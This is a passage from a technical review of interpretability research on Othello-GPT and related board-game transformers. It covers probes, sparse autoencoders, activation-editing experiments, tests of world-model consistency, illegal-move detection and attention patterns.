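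In the newest comparison, Cao and colleagues tested eight autoencoder designs on the sixth layer of Othello-GPT, each with 8,192 features, of which roughly 180 to 260 were active at a time. Reconstruction scores varied widely between the autoencoders, from 0.464 to 0.938. Some of the difference may come from training, because five of the autoencoders were Karvonen's and the other three were new ones trained on rescaled activations. Even so, a poor result from one autoencoder is weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent the board.

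Autoencoders also find features that match no fact on a researcher's list. In the six-by-six Othello model, Zhang fitted decision trees to the features of autoencoders trained on the residual stream. Simple facts about the game described 35.8% of features almost perfectly in the first layer, but only 6.8% in the last. Between 13 and 20% of features seemed to respond to something that wasn't on the list of facts. Later layers may combine the squares into something closer to a choice of moves, in which case a square-by-square board is the wrong thing to look for there.

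### Evidence that would settle the point

For the mine/yours encoding, it is unlikely that the probe, rather than the network, computes the board. The probe is linear, its accuracy far exceeds what the placement of discs can explain, and its output changes when a single move flips a disc. It is still uncertain how much a linear probe could recover from the moves if it were given more of them than Garg's floors allow.

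The most useful control would be the same linear probe trained on the complete list of moves, with a separate input for every combination of square and move number. This would directly test whether the board meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a "learned" world model. A properly trained mine/yours probe on an untrained network would serve a similar purpose; Nanda and colleagues' figure of about 35% is too low to be a useful control.

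Both tests should report accuracy separately for discs that no longer belong to the player who placed them. A baseline that ignores flips and assigns each disc to the player who placed it gets nearly all of these wrong, so a computed board would differ most from a guessed one on these discs. Breaking the results down by how many times a disc has flipped would make the test even stricter, because a disc that has flipped twice belongs to its first owner again and looks as though it had never flipped.

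Adding rough rules for flips to the floor, a few at a time, would then show how much of the board they can explain. If a few hundred rules like the one about A4 matched the probe's accuracy, the network would still have computed the board, but that accuracy would no longer be a reason to think the network had learned anything more general than those rules. If the rules were much less accurate than the probe, especially on discs that had flipped several times, people who think the network relies on such rules would have to find what else it was doing.

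## Does the network use the board that probes find?

An accurate probe does not show whether Othello-GPT bases its moves on the board the probe finds. Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the activations step by step along the gradient of a two-layer probe. The linear mine/yours probe allows a much simpler edit.

### Adding one vector

For each state of each square, the linear probe has a vector $w$ of 512 numbers, and the score for that state is the product $w \cdot x$ with the residual stream $x$. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues add the "mine" vector for that square to the stream at every layer:

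$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{\text{mine}}.$$

This raises the score for "mine" by $\alpha \lVert w_{\text{mine}} \rVert^2$, whatever the activations were before. The researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$.

After the moves f5 and f6, Black has discs on d5, e4 and f5, and White has discs on d4, e5 and f6. It is Black's turn, and the legal moves are c4, d3, e6 and f7. If an edit changes f6 from "yours" to "mine", f7 is no longer legal, because there is no white disc on f6 to capture. But c3 becomes legal, because a black disc on f6 closes the diagonal through d4 and e5. The legal moves are now c3, c4, d3 and e6. No game can reach this board after two moves, because White has just played but has only its two starting discs.

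Nanda and colleagues score the result as Li's team did, by comparing the network's four most probable moves with the four that are legal on the edited board. Without the edit, a perfect network would make two errors here, because it would include f7 and leave out c3. After a successful edit, it would make none. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 positions for each kind of edit.

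| Edit | Errors without the edit | Gradient edit | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Undo a flip from the latest move | 1.69 | not tested | 0.49 |
| Edits after move 30 | 1.99 | not tested | 0.11 |

For the third row, they subtracted the direction that a separate probe had learned for "flipped". The network then mostly predicted moves as if the disc had kept its old colour, but it made about five times as many errors as in the first row.

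The last row is surprising because of another result in the same paper. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's output matrix to each intermediate layer to find where its move predictions first became correct. From around move 30, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. This still happened when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. So the network seems to have another way of finding legal moves late in the game. Yet the edits still work there, so the board must continue to affect the final prediction. One explanation they suggest is that early layers make a rough guess and later layers use the board to correct it, but the edits don't show how much the guess and the correction each contribute.

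Like the gradient edits, vector addition fails if it is applied to too few layers. One reason may be leftover information about the original board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may also repair its own computation, as other researchers have found language models do.

### Accurate probes where edits fail

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports edits to one layer at a time. The researchers chose two possible next moves, A and B, ran the network on the game with move B, and changed one layer's activations to represent the board after move A. If the network uses the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should be similar to those it would give after move A. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games.

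The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no apparent effect, even though linear probes classify 99.5% of squares correctly there. This is probably because only the output matrix remains after the eighth layer, and a matrix can't apply a rule that depends on a combination of squares. By then the network must already have computed its move scores and added them to the stream. The board is still readable because layers add to the stream without clearing it.

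The same paper tested smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from it about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where accuracy was 91%. But editing that board did not change the network's predictions as it should have. A four-layer network with one head responded to edits much as the eight-layer one did.

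The one-layer network shows that mostly legal play and a fairly accurate probe do not establish that a network uses its board. But its board was not very accurate. Garg's baseline, which ignores flips, got 81% of squares right, and the probe only cut the errors by about half. The edit also came after the network's only MLP layer, so the test would have missed it if that layer uses a partial board assembled by the attention head. An edit between the attention head and the MLP layer would be a fairer test.

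The paper suggests that the full network may rely only on "surface statistics" late in the game. The low error that Nanda and colleagues found after move 30 counts against this, but the experiments are hard to compare. Nanda's team edited every layer and checked which moves ranked highest, while the single-layer study compared the whole set of scores. Even if the board matters less late in the game, editing it could still change which moves rank highest.

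### Replacing the whole board

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin wrote a whole board, rather than a single disc, into a copy of Othello-GPT trained on 5 million games. Baldwin chose 192 scores, three for each square, and turned them into 512 activations with the pseudo-inverse of the linear probe's matrix, which roughly reverses the probe. Baldwin then replaced the residual stream at the latest move with these activations. They can vary in at most 192 dimensions, so the edit erases whatever the network had stored in the other 320 or more.

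In one example, Baldwin ran the network on ten moves of one game and inserted the board from a different game after layer 4. The predictions still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though less cleanly than in an ordinary run. Over roughly 28,000 such edits, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when the edit came after layer 4 or 5, though the probes were most accurate after layer 6. When an edit came too early, later layers mostly restored the original board from the list of moves, while an edit that came too late destroyed part of the calculation of legal moves.

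Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found the same best depth with a different method. They trained a small network, which they call an inverse map, to predict Othello-GPT's activations from the board, then used its output to overwrite the stream after one layer. Their edit index covers only squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal. It runs from −1, when the predictions match the old board, to +1, when they match the new one. Fidelity covers all the predictions. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than leaving the network alone, and negative values are worse. Probe skill is the share of errors that a probe avoids compared with always guessing each square's most common state.

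| Edit after layer | Probe skill | Edit index | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.93 | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.95 | +0.57 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.97 | +0.81 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.97 | +0.39 | −0.21 |
| 7 | 0.98 | +0.22 | −1.03 |
| 8 | 0.98 | +0.16 | −2.08 |

The probes keep improving slightly after layer 5, while the edits become harmful. To find out why, Brodjian and colleagues stopped the later layers from drawing on earlier moves. Blocking this from layer 7 onward raised the network's loss by only 0.013 nats (the unit of its training loss). Starting at layer 6 raised it by 0.076, and starting at layer 5 or earlier raised it by more than 0.258. So by the end of layer 5, the network has taken in nearly everything it needs from the list of moves. The remaining layers work out the legal moves from what is stored at the current position.

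They also used the inverse map to write back the board the network already had. This should damage the predictions if later layers need anything else from the stream, and otherwise change nothing. The error stayed low after layers 4 and 5 and rose substantially everywhere else. The low error after those two layers is better evidence of ordinary use than a successful change to one disc, because it shows that the board alone is nearly enough to produce the normal predictions.

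### How edits go wrong

Probe vectors for different squares are not perpendicular, so editing one square can change the probe's reading of another. Adding $\alpha w$ for one square changes another square's score by $\alpha\, w \cdot w'$, where $w'$ is the second square's vector. In one of Baldwin's examples, changing A1 from white to black should have left the legal moves as they were. But the edit also turned B2 black in the network's encoding, and the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the board the probe now read. The network itself may encode neighbouring squares in overlapping directions, or the probe may have learned that their states tend to go together.

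*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) reports almost 500,000 edits to a 12-layer chess network trained on lists of moves. Each edit subtracted the probe's vector for the piece on the square to which the network gave the highest probability. The researchers measured how much probability the network gave to moves that would be legal without that piece. Without an edit the figure was 41%, because the network usually gives most of its probability to one move. With the edit it averaged 88.8%, still well below the 99.7% that the network gives to legal moves in an ordinary run.

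With random vectors of the same length, the network's top move stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% after the probe edits. So the direction of the edit matters, not just its size. However, an edit that only suppressed the network's top move would also score well on this test. One example from Davis and colleagues is more convincing. After White's e2–e4 and Black's d7–d5, the network gave 76% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They edited the representation so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5 instead, which left the white pawn on e4 with no legal move. The network then gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2, although they had not edited the representation of e4 or d2.

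The edits worked only within a range of strengths. Weaker edits did little, and edits more than ten times as strong made the network output nonsense. The student abstract *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* reports that the strength should decrease exponentially with the length of the input. Edits based on sparse autoencoders scored barely above the 41% baseline. Adding the network's own activations from six tokens later also failed, with only 62% of the probability going to moves legal in the later position. This method didn't remove any of the current activations, so the network may have been left with a mix of the two positions.

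An edit can fail even when the network uses the board, because a probe can decode the board accurately without finding a direction that controls the moves. Brodjian and colleagues trained a network on a simpler game in which players place discs next to their own and nothing flips. Legal moves still depend on the colours, and a linear probe had a skill of 0.988, but adding its vectors did not steer the network's predictions. An inverse map fitted to positions at one point in the game did steer them, with an edit index of +0.86.

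### Whether edits create unnatural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, that an edit can produce activations that never occur in an ordinary run. These can trigger a "hidden pathway" that ordinary inputs leave inactive, so the network might give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

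Grant and colleagues construct a tiny example with three hidden units, whose outputs add up to a score that is positive for class A. The first two units respond to ordinary members of class A, and the third stays at zero for every ordinary input. A researcher takes a member of class B and adds the average difference between the classes. For one of the two B inputs, the first two units stay at zero and the third rises to 0.5. The network answers "A", as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that ordinary inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues also point out that unnatural activations can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, so distance from the ordinary range doesn't by itself show that an intervention is misleading.

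The concern applies to Othello-GPT, since Nanda's method intervenes at every layer. Chawla and colleagues use the same method and find that a probe from another game works nearly as well, but they acknowledge that the method "may over-intervene". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports near-zero errors even for several edits at once, but the researchers tried many combinations of edit strengths for each test position.

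The usual reply to Grant's objection is that edits also work on boards that no game can reach. Brodjian and colleagues confirmed this for three editing methods, with edit indices between 0.79 and 0.84 for both reachable and unreachable boards. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an edit towards a reachable board can still produce unnatural activations.

A better reply is that Othello requires a much more specific response than the example with two classes. A successful edit has to make the network treat certain moves as legal and others as illegal, without affecting the rest, in a thousand different positions. A hidden pathway would need to contain much of the rules of Othello to do this, and training gives the network no reason to build a pathway it never uses. A strong edit more plausibly drives ordinary neurons beyond their normal range. A neuron that detects a line of discs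 might then activate when one disc is missing, but many such errors would make the network predict illegal moves.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested the problem directly by adding hidden pathways to four language models. On a pronoun task, measuring how far the edited activations were from ordinary ones was worse than chance at identifying edits that had worked through those pathways. Another test did better. It forces neurons later in the network back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. This test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

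Their results are fairly reassuring about probe-based edits. Hidden pathways were a particular problem for methods that train the edit itself to produce the desired answer. Probe directions are trained to predict the board, with no reward for changing the moves, although choosing an edit's strength by its results brings back some of that risk. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in one experiment on an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% did, so the problem isn't confined to models with artificial pathways.

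### A test of ordinary use

Researchers could apply Liu and Chen's test to Othello-GPT. They would edit the board representation after layer 5, keeping the probe's scores within their usual range, and hold later neurons to values that occur in real games. If the predictions still followed the edited board, hidden pathways would be an unlikely explanation. The test would be easiest to interpret for reachable boards, because ordinary runs provide a comparison.

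Researchers could measure how much the network relies on the board in normal play by combining activations from two real games. They would take the part of the residual stream that encodes the board from one game and the rest from the other, then check which game's legal moves the network predicts. Repeating this for every move number would show whether the board still determines the predictions after move 30, when the network often finds the legal moves before it has the whole board right. If the predictions matched the game that supplied the rest of the stream, researchers would have to look in that part for the shortcuts that Nanda and colleagues suspect.

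## Does the network treat identical boards as identical?

A network can base its moves on an encoded board and still lack a consistent model of the game. If it assembles the board from many loose rules, it might get a square wrong after one sequence of moves and right after another that reaches the same board.

Two orders can lead to the same board after only three moves. In the opening f5, f6, e6, the disc on e5 turns black, then white, then black again. The order e6, f6, f5 gives the same board. Black holds d5, e4, e5, e6 and f5, White holds d4 and f6, and White's only legal moves are d6 and f4. The network receives a different list of moves for each order but has to produce the same two legal moves for both.

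### Compression and distinction

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test. They treat Othello as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for which state follows each move. Each state is a board together with the player to move. Two lists of moves that reach the same state must allow the same continuations, however long. If the automaton has no redundant states, then for any two different states, at least one continuation is allowed from one but not the other.

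That difference may not show up in the next move. White can reply d6, f4 or f6 whether Black opens with f5 or e6. But f6 followed by e6 is legal only after the f5 opening, because in the other game e6 is already taken. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the shortest continuations that are legal from one but not the other.

They give an extreme example of what a test of single moves can miss. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full, a model that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one seventh will still pick a legal move more than 99% of the time.

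To apply the idea to a network, they count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Take two lists of moves that reach different boards. Let $D$ be the continuations that are legal after the first list but not the second, and $B$ the shortest of these, the true boundary. Let $\hat D$ and $\hat B$ be the corresponding sets for what the network accepts. Then

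$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat D|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap D|}{|\hat B|}.$$

These two numbers measure distinction, the ability to tell different boards apart. Compression is the precision for two lists that reach the same board. Such lists have no true boundary, so the network scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both and 0 if it doesn't. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair, and the network scored 0 if it accepted even one move after one list and rejected it after the other.

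| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model's scores are good evidence of consistency. If its local rules often produced different boards from move orders that should give the same one, some legal move would probably have dropped below 1% in one of the 30 continuations. But nearly all the test boards must have come from openings, because Vafa and colleagues used boards that at least two of their 1,000 simulated random games had reached, and random games seldom reach the same board after the first ten moves or so. The test therefore provides little evidence about late boards reached by very different routes, where imprecise rules have had more chances to produce errors.

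### How badly the championship model fails

The championship model's zero for compression is weaker evidence against it than it seems. When there are ten legal moves, a network that predicts random play well gives each about 10% and illegal moves almost nothing, so a 1% threshold clearly separates the two. A network that predicts expert play gives many legal but bad moves probabilities near or below 1%. If two move orders lead to the same board, and the network gives one of these moves 1.1% after the first order and 0.9% after the second, it fails the test. It may even be right to give different estimates, since the order in which experts play an opening can help predict their next moves.

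Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold ad hoc. Vafa's team found that it can matter a lot in networks trained on driving directions for Manhattan taxi rides. For the network trained on shortest routes, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.0001% raised compression from 0.10 to 0.70, although recall stayed below 0.3. The team reports no similar check for Othello.

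Their other Othello experiment doesn't need a threshold. The network played complete games, and at each move the researchers had a fixed chance of substituting a different legal move, either a random one or the one the network ranked lowest. The table gives the share of games in which the network never chose an illegal move.

| Chance of a substitution | Championship, random | Championship, lowest-ranked | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, lowest-ranked |
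|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The championship model depends on familiar positions. At a substitution rate of 1% per move, about 55% of 60-move games have no substitution, so most of the games that had one must have gone wrong.

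Vafa and colleagues say that this network "fails immediately", but a single illegal move makes a whole game count as a failure. When Rohekar and colleagues ran the same network on random games, 95% of its predicted moves were legal. At that rate it would complete a 60-move game without an illegal move only about 5% of the time ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$), which matches its score with 10% random substitutions. The network has no reliable model of the rules, but it probably still chose a legal move about 95% of the time in that test.

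### What carries over to new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested what a network learns from a few new examples. If training on Othello has taught the network to represent a list of moves as a board, it should generalise from board to board when it learns something new. Their test had four steps.

1. Assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all lists reaching the same board share a label.
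2. Train the network further on 100 labelled examples.
3. Record its predicted labels for other lists.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

If $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ are the predicted labels for two lists, the scores are

$$R = P(\hat y_i = \hat y_j \mid \text{same board}), \qquad D = 1 - P(\hat y_i = \hat y_j \mid \text{different boards}),$$

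rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. $R$ is high if the network gives identical boards identical labels, and $D$ is high if it doesn't lump different boards together.

The researchers compared five kinds of network, each trained on the 20 million synthetic games. The transformer had 12 layers and was larger than Othello-GPT. The other four were two recurrent networks, an RNN and an LSTM, along with Mamba and Mamba-2, and all four carry a running summary of the sequence from step to step. Each network's top choice was legal at least 99.2% of the time. In the table, networks marked "new" had no Othello training before the new task. The last two columns show results from a separate task, identifying which colour has more discs on the board.

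| Network | $R$, new | $R$, trained | $D$, new | $D$, trained | Majority colour, new | Majority colour, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

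Vafa and colleagues conclude that the trained networks don't use the board when they generalise to new tasks. But after training on 20 million games, the transformer scored no better on $R$ than it did with random weights, and worse on $D$, which raises doubts about what the scores measure.

One possible explanation is that the network uses only which squares have been played and ignores colours. Discs never leave the board, so two lists that reach the same board must contain the same moves, and this shortcut would usually group the lists correctly. It would fail on pairs such as f5, f6, d3, f4 and f5, f4, d3, f6, which contain the same moves but leave e5 white in the first case and black in the second. Vafa and colleagues tried to block the shortcut by using 210 orderings of a single set of ten moves. But they also included the position after each move, and unfinished openings often contain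 different moves.

The scores also depend on the number of examples. With 10 instead of 100, the trained transformer had an $R$ of 0.86 and a $D$ of 0.36. With 500, $R$ fell to 0.58 and $D$ rose to 0.85.

The results on the majority-colour task are more favourable. Othello training raised the transformer's accuracy by 20 percentage points on this task, which depends on the colours of all the discs and was not part of its original training. It also helped with two similar questions, about which half of the board holds more black discs and whether Black has more discs along the edges.

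According to the paper, networks with better $R$ and $D$ scores do better on these three tasks. It reports the strength of the correlation between the ratio $R/(1-D)$ and accuracy, but not the sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. These match the published sizes, but they are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. The new RNN strongly affects the correlations because its ratio is about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. At the least, the correlations don't support the claim that these scores predict what carries over.

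The paper's other main claim is that networks group boards by their legal moves. When the researchers trained a network further to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They also calculated $D$ separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, such as those after f5 and after e6. The transformer's $D$ was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. Boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble each other in other ways, and the paper doesn't give this breakdown for new networks.

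Still, the claim fits findings from Othello-GPT, where the layers after the fifth mostly turn the board into legal moves, so new training that works from the last layer would pick up those moves more easily than the board. A network can therefore represent nearly the whole board in its middle layers and still generalise from its legal moves when it is trained on only a few new examples.

### When the network breaks the rules

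Cao and colleagues sorted the synthetic model's illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without outflanking anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent.

The 7.1% probability of an illegal move that they report for move 58 is easy to misread as the risk on that one move. The paper's appendix defines it as a running total, the chance that a game has included an illegal move by then:

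$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t} (1 - p_{t'}),$$

where $p_{t'}$ is the probability that the network gives to illegal moves at move $t'$. A running total goes up even if every move is equally risky, so the increase is not evidence that the network's local rules fail more often in late positions.

The risk on a single move is much smaller. When Cao and colleagues had the network play 1,000 games by sampling from its own probabilities, 885 were legal throughout, which is roughly one illegal move in 500. The average leaves out each game after its first illegal move, so the 7.1% is lower than the 11.5% of games that contained an illegal move.

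They then tested whether the network's activations differ after an illegal move. They took games made of random legal moves, replaced one move in each with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the residual stream after the sixth layer. One probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This second probe was least accurate at identifying moves to occupied squares, although these are the easiest for a person to spot.

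Cao and colleagues also built a detector that learns only from legal games. If $z_t$ is the residual stream at move $t$, the step length is $d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$. They compare it with the average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for legal games at the same move number, then compare the four moves from $t$ onwards with the four before:

$$g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad S_t = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{3} g_{t+i} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_{t-i}\right).$$

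A high score means the activations have started to change less than usual. This may be because an illegal move outflanks no discs, so the network has no flips to record.

The detector's AUROC was about 0.68, so an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time. It did better on moves that outflank nothing (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Measuring step length in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75, though this was the best of eight autoencoders compared on the same games.

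Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the detector's scores for legal and illegal moves overlap a great deal, that it doesn't identify which rule a move broke, and that they have shown only a correlation. The overlap would be a serious problem in practice. The detector catches 66% of illegal moves at the threshold they chose for the residual stream, but it also flags 32% of legal ones. If one move in 500 is illegal, that is about 240 false alarms for every illegal move it catches. They tested the probes and the detector on moves they had inserted, not on the network's own mistakes. An inserted move is usually one to which the network gave a very low probability. The network's own illegal moves may come from positions where its representation of the board is wrong, and these could be harder to detect.

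### Training data or architecture

The synthetic and championship models have the same architecture, so architecture alone can't explain why only one of them passed the 2024 test. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa suggests that random games include the bad moves champions avoid, so a network trained on random games learns the full range of legal play.

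But the random collection is also more than 100 times as large. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of transformer on different amounts of data from each collection. The table gives the range of error rates (the percentage of top choices that were illegal) for networks that started from random weights.

| Training games | Championship games | Random games |
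|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8 | 35.6–73.6 |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7 | 23.7–37.8 |
| About 120,000 (all championship games) | 3.6–5.7 | not tested |
| 200,000 | not tested | 13.6–21.2 |
| 2 million | not tested | 7.7–16.3 |
| About 20 million (all random games) | not tested | below 0.1 |

With the same number of training games, the networks trained on expert play made fewer errors than those trained on random games. The comparison favours the expert-trained networks, since each network was tested on its own kind of game and expert games are more alike. But a network that picks an illegal move 14% of the time after training on 200,000 random games could hardly pass a test of consistency, so varied training games aren't enough if there are too few of them.

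Results from chess also cast doubt on the idea that random games are better training data. Balogh and Jelasity trained one architecture on several collections of games, then had an opponent play legal moves against each network to try to draw an illegal reply. This test requires no threshold. An opponent that moved at random drew an illegal move in 95% of games against a network trained on 500,000 random games and 82% against one trained on 500,000 high-quality games. With more data, the rate fell to 67% for 10 million random games and 11% for 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

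The Lichess network was less consistent than it appeared. Balogh and Jelasity's strongest opponent looks one move ahead for the position in which the network gives an illegal reply the highest probability. It made the network play an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with ten moves from the training data, but in 86% of those that began with 60 random moves. The network avoided illegal moves mostly by choosing moves that led to familiar positions, as the championship model did in Othello. The same opponent drew illegal moves from the network trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time, even from familiar openings, so that many random games were not enough to produce a consistent chess network.

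Architecture may matter too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) argues that a transformer is under little pressure to compress the past into a single consistent state, because it can look back at any earlier move. The paper proposes training the transformer to predict its next internal vector from the current vector and the next move, in addition to predicting the next move. It reports better results on tests of world models, although this method changes the training objective and keeps the transformer architecture.

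Vafa's 2025 paper also contains some evidence for this view, from a much simpler world than Othello. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this world to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out whether it has jumped left, jumped right or stayed put. With five pads, the transformer had the lowest $D$ and the lowest $R$ of the five trained networks. Its $R$ was 0.48, while the others ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. In Othello, however, the transformer had the highest $R$, so the experiments don't show that transformers have a general disadvantage.

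Researchers could separate the causes by training the same Othello network on four collections: 120,000 random games, 20 million random games, 120,000 expert games, and 20 million games between strong programs, with enough variation to avoid repeats. If the network trained on 20 million strong games passed, the championship model's main problem would have been too little data. If it failed while the network trained on 20 million random games passed, the lack of bad moves in strong play would be the better explanation. Repeating the experiment with a recurrent network would show how much the architecture contributes.

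The test should use late boards that players can reach by many orders of moves, and check whether the network's top choice is legal after each order. For networks trained on random games, researchers could also compare the probabilities of all moves, which should be the same for every order. Where they differ, a probe could show whether the network encoded two different boards or encoded the same board and worked out different moves from it.

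## Why attention maps over moves do not show the board

Othello-GPT can't build a board without attention, yet nothing in its attention maps looks like one. Most of the maps are striped.

### Heads that follow one player

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* sorts the heads of an eight-layer, eight-head network into four types. A "mine" head attends to moves by the player about to move, and a "theirs" head to moves by the player who has just moved. Because the players alternate, both attend to every other move, which produces the stripes. Only the theirs head attends to the latest move, so the diagonal is filled in its map and almost empty in the mine head's map. A "first" head attends only to the opening move, and a "last" head only to the latest move or the one before it.

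The table gives the percentage of heads of each type in each layer. One head makes up 12.5% of a layer. Where a figure is not a multiple of 12.5%, some heads presumably change type from one game to another.

| Layer | Mine | Theirs | First | Last | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
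| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 | 0 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |

Averaged over all layers, about 70% of heads follow one player. The paper says the first four layers contain only such heads, but its figures show three heads in the first layer and two in the second that fit none of the types.

The striped heads in early layers spread their attention weight over the whole game so far, while those in later layers concentrate it on recent moves. The researchers suspect that the network has mostly computed the board state by layer 5 and that the last heads then pass on the result. This fits the editing experiments, in which changes to the network's board worked best after layer 4 or 5. The researchers are less sure about the early heads. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, an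 earlier version of the same study, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang mention that these heads may be idle. A head's weights must add up to 1, so even a head that copies nothing useful has to give weight to some moves.

Nanda and colleagues found the same stripes in the original Othello-GPT. In its first layer, heads 4 and 7 attend only to "my" moves and heads 1, 3 and 8 only to "your" moves. To see how this affects the model's representation of the board, they compared games that included a move to A4 with copies in which another legal move replaced it, and measured how much each head's output changed the probe's reading of A4 as empty. Different heads marked A4 as occupied depending on who had played there.

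However, stripes are weak evidence that a network uses a board. They also appear in a one-layer network, and one-layer networks did not respond properly when researchers edited their boards.

A one-layer model trained on noughts and crosses suggests that the stripes serve to separate the two players' moves when ownership affects which moves are legal. Early in the game nobody can win, so the legal moves depend only on which squares are full, not on who filled them. One head separates the players' moves only once a win is possible. Its map shows when ownership starts to matter, but not where either player's marks are.

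### Nearly the same map for every game

The bachelor's thesis that tested flipping neurons also measured how much Othello-GPT's attention maps change from game to game. Over 200 games, the variance of the attention weights averaged 0.0007, and the student concluded that the patterns are almost constant.

That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026, compared with an average weight of about 0.033 (a map of 59 moves has 1,770 cells that share a total weight of 59). A single cell can therefore vary a good deal in relative terms, though variation of this size does not move the stripes. An average over all heads could also hide a few heads that vary much more.

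He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the cause of the stripes in a smaller Othello network with six layers and 128 numbers at each position. They used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream into features. Before the softmax, a head's score for two moves is

$$x_t W_Q W_K^{\top} x_s^{\top},$$

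where $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the vectors at the two moves, written as rows. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. For one head that attends to the opponent's moves, He and colleagues examined the score between moves 14 and 13. The largest contributions came from the position embeddings and from features that record which player made the move. The head therefore seems to select moves by who made them, with little regard to the square. (The method explains individual scores, but not how the softmax weighs them against each other.)

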